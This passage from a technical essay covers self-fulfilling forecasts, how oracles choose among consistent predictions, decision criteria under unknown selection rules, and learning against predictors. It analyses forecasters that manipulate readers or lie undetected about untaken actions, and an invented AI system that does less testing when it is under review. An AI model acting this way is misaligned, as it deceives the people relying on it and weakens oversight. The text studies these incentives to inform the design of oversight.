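Hardt's model has at most one consistent forecast, unless the feedback exactly reproduces the prediction, because watching time is a straight-line function of the prediction. His result therefore doesn't settle how a predictor chooses between several. The bank's response is a curve that crosses the line of consistent forecasts three times, and Hardt's penalty can act as a selection rule there. If the developers add 0.2*p*<sup>2</sup> to the squared error, retraining from any starting point leads to a forecast of about 6.5%, with a true chance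 of a run of about 7.7%. If they train the program to forecast the bank's survival instead, the same penalty pushes the forecast of survival down, and the true chance of a run ends up at about 92%. Developers commonly add similar penalties to help a model generalise to new data, without meaning to choose between outcomes.

### One quantity and several oracle designs

Different designs can lead the same oracle to forecasts at opposite ends of its range. Suppose an oracle forecasts a number between −5 and 5, and people's reactions to the forecast *x* affect the result. The average result is 2*x* + 2 for *x* below −1 and *x* + 1 for *x* between −1 and 1. Above 1, it follows a curve that meets the forecast at *x* = 4. The consistent forecasts, where the average result equals the forecast, are −2 and 4.

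How much the results vary also depends on the forecast. They don't vary for forecasts of −2.5 or below. Their standard deviation is 1 for forecasts between −2.5 and 1, and equals the forecast for forecasts above 1. At a consistent forecast, the average squared error equals the variance, which is 1 at −2 and 16 at 4. In a tiny range around 2.5, the forecast misleads its readers into making it come true exactly, so its error is zero.

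| Oracle design | Forecast | Average result | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the average of past results, starting well above −2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Reports the average of past results, starting well below −2 | −5 | −8 | 9 |
| Minimises its error, whole numbers only | −2 or −3 | −2 or −4 | 1 |
| Minimises its error, tenths allowed | 2.5 | 2.5, by manipulation | 0 |
| Learns only from occasions when nobody sees its answer | 1 | 2 | 2 |

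The oracle that reports past averages doesn't account for its own influence. If its forecast starts above −2, the results tend to exceed it, so the forecast rises to 4, which has the larger error of the two consistent forecasts. If the forecast starts below −2, it falls to the end of the oracle's range, where it isn't consistent.

An oracle that minimises its error avoids 4. If it can report only whole numbers, it is indifferent between −2 and −3, although only −2 comes true. If it can report tenths, the best honest-looking forecast is −2.5, with an error of 0.25, but an oracle that tries every option also finds the manipulative forecast. Restricting the oracle to whole numbers protects readers here only because none of them lies in the dangerous range.

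The oracle in the last row learns from occasions when its developers hide its answer and people act as if its forecast were 0. The average result is then 1, so it reports 1. It can't gain by manipulating readers, because nobody reads its answer on the occasions it learns from. But once people read the forecast of 1, the average result becomes 2. Heitzig objects that such an oracle describes the wrong world, since anyone who has read its answer knows that the answer wasn't hidden.

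### Is choosing a fixed point a form of agency?

A predictor that selects the best-scoring consistent forecast compares possible futures by a standard of its own and brings about the one it ranks highest. This arguably makes it an agent, even if it only answers questions. Its goal would be a predictable world, and the better it understood its readers, the more futures it could choose from. Heitzig worries similarly about any predictor that chooses its own selection rule, because a capable system could learn to use that freedom to get outcomes it likes.

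The reply is that self-reference alone doesn't create such a goal. For example, a reflective oracle is a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. If asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability above one half, the oracle must say yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly one half, it may answer at random.

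A program can query the oracle with this question about itself, then output 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An oracle that always answers yes is right, because the program then always outputs 1. An oracle that always answers no is also right, and so is one that answers yes half the time, because the probability of a 1 is then exactly one half. The definition requires only correct answers and includes no score for ranking these three solutions, so it does not select one.

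This counters the claim that every self-referential predictor must be an agent. But a working predictor still has to arrive at one solution, and its developers may introduce a preference without noticing. Suppose a company trains 20 forecasters with stop-gradients, and some settle on a 20% chance of a bank run and others on 95%. Both forecasts are consistent, but their average squared errors are 0.16 and 0.05. If the company keeps the forecaster with the best record, it will probably keep one that makes a run 95% likely, even though no forecaster learned to prefer runs.

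*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists this kind of selection as one of four ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even if no training step directly rewards it for doing so. The other three are that a model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, that it might learn on historical data and then generalise to cases where it can affect the outcome, and that developers might build powerful models by some method other than small training steps.

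Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to keep the preference from arising. In their design, Scientist AI, the effects of publishing a forecast influence neither the predictor's training nor the choice of future predictors. They argue that a predictor would need to make coordinated errors across many questions to cause serious harm, and that training would rarely produce such errors by accident. Separate code decides which answers to release. According to Heitzig, they want this code to break ties between consistent forecasts using criteria that people have written down in advance and can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. That would be a form of benign selection, as long as the prediction of harm is right.

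Heitzig proposes a design that removes the predictor's choice. His oracle reports a set of probabilities, and a reader may narrow the set and act on any part of it. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that would result from readers doing this, and the oracle reports the smallest such set. He proves that one always exists.

If the oracle must answer with a range, and certain assumptions about readers hold, one end of the smallest range is the chance of the event when the oracle declines to answer. The other end is the consistent forecast that repeated questioning would reach from there. For the bank, the oracle answers "10% to 40%" if the chance of a run without an answer is 40%, and "60% to 90%" if that chance is 60%.

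This rule is easy to audit, but it still favours one outcome, and which one depends on where the bank would have been without a forecast. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every consistent forecast. In his startup example, it gives the founder a range from 0.1 to 0.9, which treats the possibilities evenly but tells her very little. Either version requires an estimate of how people would react to answers the oracle never gives, and he leaves open how to obtain one.

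### Forecasts for each possible response

A forecaster can sometimes avoid the choice by making a separate forecast for each possible response. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a health authority that imposes social distancing when it expects many infections, and the distancing then prevents them. No single forecast of infections can be right, but the pair "many without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the authority does. They prove that exactly one conditional forecast is correct if the forecast affects the outcome only through a response that the forecaster can condition on, and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. For the bank, the response consists of thousands of separate withdrawals, so a usable condition would be harder to find.

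Conditional forecasts also give a forecaster a new way to manipulate decisions, because only the forecast for the chosen action is checked against what happens. In an example Hudson repeats from Othman and Sandholm (2010), a decision-maker wants the action that is most likely to succeed. Action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 25%. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it is honest, the decision-maker picks A and the forecaster averages −0.69. If it is honest about B but claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker picks B, the forecaster averages −0.56, and nobody discovers the lie. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats actions and outcomes alike can prevent this when a single forecaster advises a decision-maker who always picks the action that looks best.

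Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If both give the false forecast for A, each gets 0. But if one honestly reports 50% for A, and the decision-maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast, she picks A. The honest forecaster then averages −0.69 and the other −0.92, so the honest one gains 0.22. Steering her towards a more predictable action gives neither forecaster an advantage, because it raises both scores equally.

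Hudson proves that under this scoring and decision rule, the decision-maker picks her best action in every equilibrium, and all the forecasters are honest about that action. He also proves that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scoring of this form guarantees both results. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce honest conditional forecasts by accident.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A random neural network set the true probabilities, and a decision-maker with random preferences favoured the actions that looked best. Hudson let the training gradients pass through her decision so that the models could learn to exploit it. Without competition, the models became the most accurate about the actions she took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply.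 Her results stopped improving when that fall began. When the models competed under zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and her results kept improving.

In another test, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate her. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same model removed the manipulation faster than training that ignored the forecast's influence. He suggests that small disagreements created an incentive for the more accurate version to get its action chosen.

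The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one forecaster instead knows nothing and always gives success and failure equal chances, its score is the same whatever happens, so subtracting it from a better-informed rival's score leaves the rival with its original reason to prefer B. Forecasts for actions that the decision-maker doesn't take can also remain somewhat false. Hudson describes a rule that always chooses an action on which the forecasters disagree. This makes them honest about every action, but even slight errors in their forecasts could lead the rule to a terrible choice.

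The list of actions must also be detailed enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster can still influence what she orders there. Hudson shows that the number of comparisons the diner needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, so a long list isn't a serious obstacle.

Competition over a single public forecast, with no list of actions, makes the forecaster honest but doesn't determine which consistent forecast it publishes. Suppose the newspaper publishes one forecaster's prediction about the bank, and a rival then submits its own privately. If the published forecast is 0%, the rival can report the true 4.5% and win. If it is 10%, 50% or 90%, the rival can do no better than repeat it, and both score zero.

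## Which robustness criterion to use when the selection rule is unknown

Even developers who control a predictor's training may not know which consistent forecast it will make, and the people who deal with it usually know less, but they still have to choose policies. Since the 1940s, statisticians and economists have proposed several criteria for choosing when the result depends on something unknown. We can apply them here by treating the predictor's selection rule as the unknown.

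### Two policies and five criteria

Suppose an agent can choose a safe policy S or a risky policy R. Under either policy, predictions *a* and *b* would each come true if made, and she doesn't know which one the predictor would make.

| Policy | Predictor prefers *a* | Predictor prefers *b* |
|---|---|---|
| S | 40 | 40 |
| R | 100 | 30 |

Let *V*(*π*, *s*) be the average earnings of policy *π* under selection rule *s*. The least controversial criterion is dominance. One policy dominates another if *V* is at least as high under every *s* and higher under at least one. The agent should discard any dominated policy. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, calls this the principle of admissibility and thinks it inexcusable to ignore. Dominance doesn't help here, because neither policy dominates the other.

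Maximin, which comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, ranks policies by their worst-case value:

max<sub>*π*</sub> min<sub>*s*</sub> *V*(*π*, *s*).

S guarantees 40 and R guarantees 30, so a maximin agent picks S.

Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one available under the same selection rule. The agent minimises her largest possible shortfall:

min<sub>*π*</sub> max<sub>*s*</sub> [max<sub>*π*′</sub> *V*(*π*′, *s*) − *V*(*π*, *s*)].

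S falls short by 60 if the predictor prefers *a*, while R falls short by 10 if it prefers *b*, so she picks R. Sinn (1980) credits this rule to Niehans in 1948 and Savage in 1951. Savage preferred the word "loss", because "regret" suggests that the agent will find out what she missed.

An agent who can give each selection rule a probability *P*(*s*) can maximise expected value, ∑<sub>*s*</sub> *P*(*s*)*V*(*π*, *s*). If *a* has probability *q*, R is better when 100*q* + 30(1 − *q*) > 40, which means *q* > 1/7. Savage also gave the classic defence of this criterion when he proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as though she had such probabilities.

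Finally, an adviser could report each policy's whole range, which is 40 to 40 for S and 30 to 100 for R, and leave the choice to someone else. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a way to choose between ranges in 1951. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he wanted a rule for cases where the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities. The agent picks a weight *α* between 0 and 1 and maximises

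*α* max<sub>*s*</sub> *V*(*π*, *s*) + (1 − *α*) min<sub>*s*</sub> *V*(*π*, *s*).

She picks R if *α* is above 1/7. The threshold for *q* is also 1/7, but *α* measures her optimism, while *q* measures her belief about the predictor. The two lead to different choices once some policy does well under *b*.

### An option that changes the choice without being chosen

Suppose the agent thinks of a third policy, T, which earns 0 if the predictor prefers *a* and 95 if it prefers *b*.

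| Policy | Earnings under *a* | Earnings under *b* | Regret under *a* | Regret under *b* | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 40 | 40 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| R | 100 | 30 | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| T | 0 | 95 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The agent who minimises her largest regret now switches from R to S, although she doesn't choose T. Yet if she compared the policies two at a time, she would prefer R to T and both of them to S. When only T and S are available, the largest regret is 40 for T and 55 for S.

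Savage credits this objection to Herman Chernoff and compares the agent to a customer who switches from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has geese. He concedes that a rule allowing this switch can't be selecting the best option, and defends it only as a rule of thumb. He finds the same switch natural in a banquet committee that was about to agree on chicken and compromises on duck after learning that goose is available. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that maximin never produces such a switch, because a policy's worst case doesn't depend on which other policies are available.

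One reason to switch is that an agent who chose R could miss out on at most 10 before T was available, and now she could miss out on 65. That matters if her employer will later compare her results with what she could have earned. The effect of new options is also limited. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe a condition from the economist Jörg Stoye that minimax regret does meet. If some existing option is at least as good as a new one in every scenario, adding the new option can't change the choice unless it is itself chosen. If T earned only 40 under *b*, the agent would stay with R. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps the same condition.

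Still, the switch is a serious fault when nobody has fixed the list of policies. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms bidding for public projects could exploit it. A firm selling S could submit T with no hope of winning, and so take the contract from the firm selling R. An agent facing a predictor can always think of more policies, so she would need a reason to stop at a particular list. In this table, S also never has the highest expected value, whatever the agent believes about the predictor. R has the highest if *q* is above 13/33 (about 0.39), and T has the highest if *q* is below that.

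Expected value also depends on an arbitrary choice of probabilities. Sinn argues that under complete ignorance each possibility should get the same probability. If *a* and *b* are equally likely, R averages 65 and T 47.5. But if the modeller lists three separate reasons the predictor might select *b* and only one reason it might select *a*, and counts each reason as a possibility, *a* gets a probability of 1/4. T then averages 71.25 and R 47.5.

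Hurwicz's rule doesn't depend on how finely the modeller divides the possibilities, because it ignores every payoff except each policy's best and worst. Hurwicz proved that only these two payoffs can matter if the ranking meets some basic consistency requirements and two plausible conditions. The first condition is that relabelling the selection rules makes no difference. The second is that merging two selection rules makes no difference if each policy under comparison earns the same under both. With three selection rules, merging the last two and relabelling shows that a policy earning 0, 100 and 100 ranks equally with one earning 100, 0 and 0, and therefore with one earning 0, 0 and 100. Yet the first of these policies dominates the last. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* points out that the conditions become contradictory if we also require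 the agent to prefer a policy to any that it dominates.

The mathematician John Milnor compared criteria of this kind by the axioms they satisfy. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) credits his paper *Games Against Nature* (1951) with identifying a set of axioms that only Hurwicz's weighted average satisfies. For the agent with three policies, the weighted average never favours T, because R has the better best case and the better worst case. But if the predictor prefers *b*, T earns 65 more than R. An adviser who reports only each policy's range of earnings hides this difference, so it is better to report what each policy earns under each selection rule.

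### A hidden preference or an opponent

The columns of the table describe a predictor with a fixed preference, which the agent doesn't know and can't affect. An adversarial predictor's choice depends on her payoffs, so it chooses *b* if she adopts R and *a* if she adopts T. Against this predictor, she earns 40 from S, 30 from R and 0 from T.

Against such an opponent, maximin isn't especially cautious, since it picks the policy that earns the most. Regret calculated from the columns is misleading because it counts 100 against S as a missed gain, though R would never have earned it. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* describes Wald's maximin rule as an adaptation of John von Neumann's game theory, with nature as the antagonist. Savage thought it was a serious misunderstanding to read minimax regret as a game against nature. Von Neumann's argument relied on each player respecting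 the other's intelligence, but an opponent like the weather has no intelligence.

If the preference is fixed, maximin can make an agent ignore useful evidence. Suppose only S and R are available, and a test identifies with 99% accuracy which prediction the predictor prefers. An agent who adopts R when the test indicates *a*, and S otherwise, averages 99.4 if the predictor prefers *a* and 39.9 if it prefers *b*. The maximin agent rejects this plan because always adopting S guarantees 40. It therefore loses 59.4 if the predictor prefers *a*, and gains 0.1 if it prefers *b*. The plan's largest regret is 0.6, so an agent who minimises maximum regret would adopt it.

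Savage makes the same objection with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it has a payoff of −1, while using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it isn't. A maximin agent replaces the ladder no matter how many tests suggest it is sound. Kosoy and Appel's agent avoids this if she gives the two hypotheses separate weights. Savage didn't end up trusting minimax regret much either, and in the preface to the 1972 edition he lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

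Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, where each cost was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Minimising the largest cost, which is maximin applied to costs, gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. Minimising the average cost, which requires knowing that the scenarios are equally likely, would have given 0.325. Minimax regret came close to this best possible result without using the probabilities. But the test treats the scenario as fixed before the choice, so it doesn't show how the rules perform against opponents.

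Maximin does badly when one scenario is bad for every option, because the choice then depends only on that scenario. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found a similar problem when training AI agents. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns almost the highest possible average reward, so training for expected value may never correct it. Training on the mazes where the mouse's regret is largest corrects for this by selecting mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Training on the mazes with the lowest reward can fail, because it may select mazes where no policy does well. In their experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they still sometimes produced mice that ignored the cheese.

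The mouse can see where the cheese is, so one policy can be best in every maze. The agent doesn't know the predictor's selection rule, and every policy in her table therefore involves some regret.

She may not even know whether the predictor is adversarial. Suppose she thinks it is with probability *w*, and otherwise has a fixed preference that is equally likely to be *a* or *b*. R then averages 30*w* + 65(1 − *w*), which is more than S earns if *w* is below 5/7. Trying R once would earn her at most 10 less than S, and a result of 100 would rule out an adversarial predictor. After a result of 30, she would not know whether the predictor is adversarial, in which case T would earn 0, or just prefers *b*, in which case T would earn 95. She could find out by trying R again if its two payoffs were swapped, because an adversarial predictor would switch to *a*, while one with a fixed preference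 for *b* would still choose *b*.

### When tossing a coin helps

If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between R and T, she averages 50 if the predictor prefers *a* and 62.5 if it prefers *b*. Tossing the coin therefore dominates S. The highest average she can guarantee is 57.6, which she earns in both cases by adopting R with probability 95/165, or about 58%.

Savage's version of minimax regret allows randomising between policies. With all three policies available, its solution is to choose R with probability of about 61% and T otherwise, and never S. So the switch from R to S depends on forbidding randomisation. But Savage shows that in other problems, an option that is never chosen can still change the choice among the others, even when randomising is allowed. Randomising never helps an agent who maximises expected value against a fixed preference, because the expected value of a mixture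 is an average of its options' expected values and can't exceed the highest of them.

The guaranteed average of 57.6 still holds against a predictor that knows only her probabilities, because both of its predictions give her the same average. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player in a zero-sum game loses nothing by revealing her chosen probabilities. The guarantee fails if an adversarial predictor can foresee how the coin will land. It then chooses *b* whenever she is about to adopt R and *a* whenever she is about to adopt T, and her average falls to about 17, which is worse than she would get from S.

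*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) discusses a case where tossing a coin saves lives. Death predicts whether a traveller will go to Damascus or Aleppo and waits for him there. The philosopher Arif Ahmed adds the option of paying $1 to decide by a coin that Death cannot predict. Half of those who pay survive, and nearly everyone else dies. If Death knew the coin's odds, a fair coin would still save half, but one that sent travellers to Damascus 90% of the time would save only 10%, because Death would wait in Damascus.

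A predictor that reads the probabilities can remove the benefit of randomising by penalising anyone who does it, as Nozick's being does. If the predictor in the table allowed only 20 to anyone who randomised, S would again give the best guarantee.

When others respond to the agent's probabilities in a more gradual way, the best policy depends on the exact response. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p* and Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability *F*(*p*), the payoffs give Dorothea an average of

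2(1 − *p*) + 3*F*(*p*)<sup>2</sup>.

In one version, *F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*<sup>2</sup> − (4/3)*p*<sup>3</sup>. Dorothea then earns 2.08 if she always cooperates or never does, and 2.19 if she cooperates about 88% of the time. In another, *F*(*p*) is the square root of 0.8*p* + 0.1, and she earns 2.3 + 0.4*p* on average, so she should always cooperate.

### Judging decision theories by their success

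Some philosophers hope to avoid arguing about criteria by checking which agents end up richer. Greene develops this idea into a method, proposing that decision theorists should work like scientists testing medicines, with thought experiments in place of clinical trials. The theorist describes everything the agent believes about the problem, imagines a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, and works out the average payout.

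Comparing acts with the boxes' contents held fixed favours two-boxing, while comparing whole decision theories favours those that recommend one-boxing, even when the boxes are transparent. Greene prefers to compare theories because he finds it odd to treat rationality as a hindrance. He limits the comparison to problems that are fair in roughly Yudkowsky and Soares's sense.

The timing of the test also matters. Greene starts the experiment when the agent can first adopt a theory, so the theory cannot influence a prediction made before the agent was born. Cooper and colleagues similarly warn that if the predictor examined the agent's DNA at birth, causal decision theory recommends two-boxing at any later time, even to someone planning long before she sees the boxes.

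Greene defines a reliable predictor as one that is likely to predict one-boxing when the agent one-boxes, and two-boxing when she two-boxes. Under the simple transparent-box rule, an agent who one-boxes only if B is full always faces a reliable predictor in this sense. But if the selection rule is unknown, she has no definite average payout, even if her beliefs are accurate.

The same problem arises if we test S and R on 1,000 predictors each. If 10% of them prefer *a*, R averages 37 and loses to S, which scores 40, but if 20% do, R averages 44 and wins. The result therefore depends on which predictors we recruit, and if we recruit adversaries, S always wins.

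Greene could reply that the agent's beliefs should include a probability for each selection rule. The experiment would then use those probabilities, and success would mean the highest expected value. If she has no such probabilities, he allows that a principle such as minimax regret might apply, but he doesn't defend one. He argues that failing to construct an experiment for some problems shouldn't affect our verdict on the others, which seems right. But it means that an agent who doesn't know the selection rule can't use success to choose a criterion. She could call S successful for its guarantee of 40, or R for its chance of 100, and she couldn't work out from the payouts alone which to value more.

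## Evaluating AI policies against overseers that model them

How successful a policy looks depends on which predictors it meets, including when developers test an AI system. The overseer, which may be a person or another model, predicts or simulates the system's behaviour and uses the result to decide whether to grant it access or what grade to give it. If the overseer could respond in more than one way and still predict correctly, the system's score depends on which response the overseer chooses.

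In an invented example, a company is choosing between two AI systems that fix software bugs. Each morning, an overseer predicts whether the system will run the full set of tests that day or only a quick check. If the overseer expects full tests, it gives the system direct access to the product. If it expects quick checks, a person reviews every fix and runs the full tests herself. One day in ten, the work involves sensitive code, and a person reviews it regardless of the prediction.

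System A always runs the full tests. System B runs them when it has direct access, but makes only quick checks under review, since the reviewer will run the full tests anyway. With direct access, each system fixes 90 bugs a day. Under review, A fixes 40 and B fixes 60.

| System | Overseer expects full tests | Overseer expects quick checks | Average fixes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Direct access, full tests: right | Review, full tests: wrong | 85 |
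| B | Direct access, full tests: right | Review, quick checks: right | 87 or 60 |

A averages 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85 fixes a day. B averages 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 87 if the overseer expects full tests, and 60 if it expects quick checks. Either expectation about B would prove correct. B averages 2 more fixes a day than A with a trusting overseer, but 25 fewer with a wary one. A developer who ran only one of these tests would see no sign that the ranking could be reversed.

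### Learning when others respond to the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how AI systems learn when their surroundings respond to their policy. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the agent's act. In a Newcomblike decision process, they also depend on the policy *π*, which gives the probability of each act in each state. The transition function is *T*(*s*, *a*, *π*) and the reward function is *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′, *π*).

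Their main example is a self-driving car that should arrive quickly and avoid collisions. Suppose its developers choose a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day. Other drivers can't tell which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way. The careful days probably look better, because the fall in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But if the company then deploys thousands of careful cars, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks. They cut in and refuse to give way, so journeys become much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment didn't measure this effect because other drivers didn't know when the car was being careful. Bell and colleagues cite reports of people bullying timid self-driving cars in this way.

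They analyse value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each act in each state. Such a learner mostly takes the act with the highest estimate and occasionally tries the others. Let *q*<sub>*π*</sub>(*a* | *s*) be the true expected reward, including discounted future rewards, from taking act *a* in state *s* when the agent otherwise follows *π*. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every act it might take is best by this measure:

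*π*(*a* | *s*) > 0 only if *a* maximises *q*<sub>*π*</sub>(*a* | *s*).

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner converges to a policy, that policy is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. The theorem requires that the learner eventually takes the acts it rates highest, and that its value estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If some other act had a higher expected reward under the final policy, the learner would eventually rate it higher and change its behaviour.

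Their version of Newcomb's problem shows why this can be bad for the learner. The transparent box contains 5, and the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with probability *p*, the agent's own probability of one-boxing. One-boxing earns 10*p* on average, and two-boxing earns 10*p* + 5. Whatever its policy, the learner finds that two-boxing earns 5 more, so the only ratifiable policy is always to two-box, which earns 5. Always one-boxing would earn 10, but no learner of this kind can converge to it.

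### When training could reward several policies

The theorem limits which policies learning can end at, but may leave several. In one of Bell and colleagues' games, two players each choose *a* or *b*. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 if they differ. The second player draws its choice from the first player's policy. If the first player chooses *a* with probability *p*, then choosing *a* yields 2*p* on average and choosing *b* yields 1 − *p*. Three policies are ratifiable: always *a*, always *b*, and *a* with probability 1/3.

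Suppose the second player is an overseer that prepares for whatever it predicts the system will do. Bell and colleagues don't trace which policy a learner would reach here, but we can infer how early responses might decide it. The learner starts by choosing each act half the time. In one run out of four, the overseer happens to prepare for *b* both the first time the learner tries *a* and the first time it tries *b*, so the learner gets 0 for *a* and 1 for *b*.

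The learner now rates *b* higher, so it chooses *b* 90% of the time and explores *a* in the other 10%. At these rates, *b* yields an average reward of 0.9 and *a* only 0.2, because the overseer usually prepares for *b*. Exploration therefore tends to confirm the learner's mistake. The learner's reward approaches 1 as it explores less, while in a run with luckier early draws it approaches 2. The overseer predicts the final behaviour correctly in both runs, so its later accuracy doesn't show that its early responses helped produce that behaviour.

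Bell and colleagues' model needs one probability distribution over rewards for each policy, but B's policy is compatible with two different treatments. The model therefore cannot describe system B until someone specifies the selection rule. It can then show what training would do under that rule, but it cannot predict which rule will apply.

### Learning that never settles

A ratifiable policy always exists if the surroundings respond continuously to the policy, but a learner may never reach it. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, a traveller gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him. Death chooses each city with the same probability as the traveller does. The only ratifiable policy, tossing a fair coin, is also the best and earns 5 on average.

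A learner that takes its highest-rated act except when exploring never chooses Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability, so it can't converge. It keeps going to Damascus until its estimate for Damascus falls below its estimate for Aleppo, then switches. If its visits even out over time, an evaluator who only counted them would see the same split as under the best policy. But the learner's choice on any given trip is almost certain, so Death is waiting for it nearly every time.

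Other learners choose higher-rated acts more often and gradually sharpen this preference. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5, these learners could reach the best policy, going to Aleppo two times in three, but did so reliably only if they sharpened their preference slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three acts in which the rewards push such a learner away from the only ratifiable policy, and prove that the learner's policy almost surely never settles.

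Their last example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, with 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. In simulations, learners cycled between the three acts, and for one type of learner the cycles kept getting longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that these learners never converge, but have not proved it. If they are right, a developer who tests such a system at the end of training will get results that depend partly on when training stopped.

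### What later work adds

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports a related effect in a language model, Kimi K2.6. The researchers told the model that it was playing a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and graded each by its average payoff against the other 15.

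With these payoffs, each defecting answer outscores each cooperating one by 17/15 (about 1.13) whenever a group contains both kinds. Training reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so it favours defection, even though a group that always cooperated would do better than one that always defected.

After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On a benchmark of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 changed the other way. The researchers designed the training to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. Still, the choice of how to score answers against copies changed which decision theory the model endorsed in abstract discussion.

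A learner could avoid the limits of ratifiability by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single acts. Bell and colleagues mention this remedy but don't know how practical it is. The program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* works this way, but it is given the predictor's response to each policy in advance, information that a developer testing system B doesn't have.

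### Testing by simulation

An overseer can also run a copy of the system before deciding how to treat it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) model this in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* as a game in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of hiring an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect, so she doesn't hire it.

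Now suppose that Alice can simulate the AI for $7,000, and that the AI either can't tell whether she has done so or can't react to it. In one equilibrium, she still walks away. In another, Bobble has the AI defect 7% of the time. Trusting it blindly then costs Alice an average of 7% × $100,000 = $7,000 compared with avoiding every defection, which is the same as the price of simulating. She simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. Defecting therefore earns Bobble an average of $150,000/6 = $25,000, the same as cooperating. Alice gains $16,250 on average.

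If simulation took slightly fewer resources, Bobble would defect less often. Alice wouldn't simulate more often, because her rate of simulation has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

By simulating the AI, Alice learns what it will do, but not which reply to choose when two are equally good for her. Kovařík and colleagues usually fix one rule for breaking such ties. They prove that the choice of rule makes no difference exactly when the tied replies are also equally good for the AI. Otherwise, each rule defines a different game, and simulation can add different equilibria in each.

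For example, suppose Bobble could charge a fee that takes the entire $50,000 profit. A simulation would show Alice that she gains nothing whether or not she hires the AI. As in the trust-or-audit game, a small change of policy breaks the tie and loses almost nothing, since Bobble can leave her a dollar and keep the rest.

The problem is harder when there are two incompatible ways to cooperate. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' games, each player gets 25 if they cooperate in the same way and loses 999 if they use different ways. If Alice simulates the AI five times in six and otherwise assumes it will use the first way, an AI that uses the first way earns 25 for its company. One that uses the second averages 5/6 × 25 − 1/6 × 999, or about −146. The two AIs would score the same if Alice always simulated, and their scores would swap if she assumed the second way instead of the first.

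Simulation helps both players when a lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, the simulating player's choice between equally good options doesn't affect the other player, and simulating reduces the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount. It can also harm both. In one example, two people could start a successful business, but one could then simulate the other's choice of password and steal the profits. The other expects this and refuses to take part.

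Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulation also reveals the result of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) drops this assumption, so the simulator learns the odds but not the result. Simulation can still increase cooperation if the simulator has options between full trust and none, or if the players face problems of both trust and coordination. Working out whether simulation helps is NP-hard in general.

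### How model judges treat near-equals

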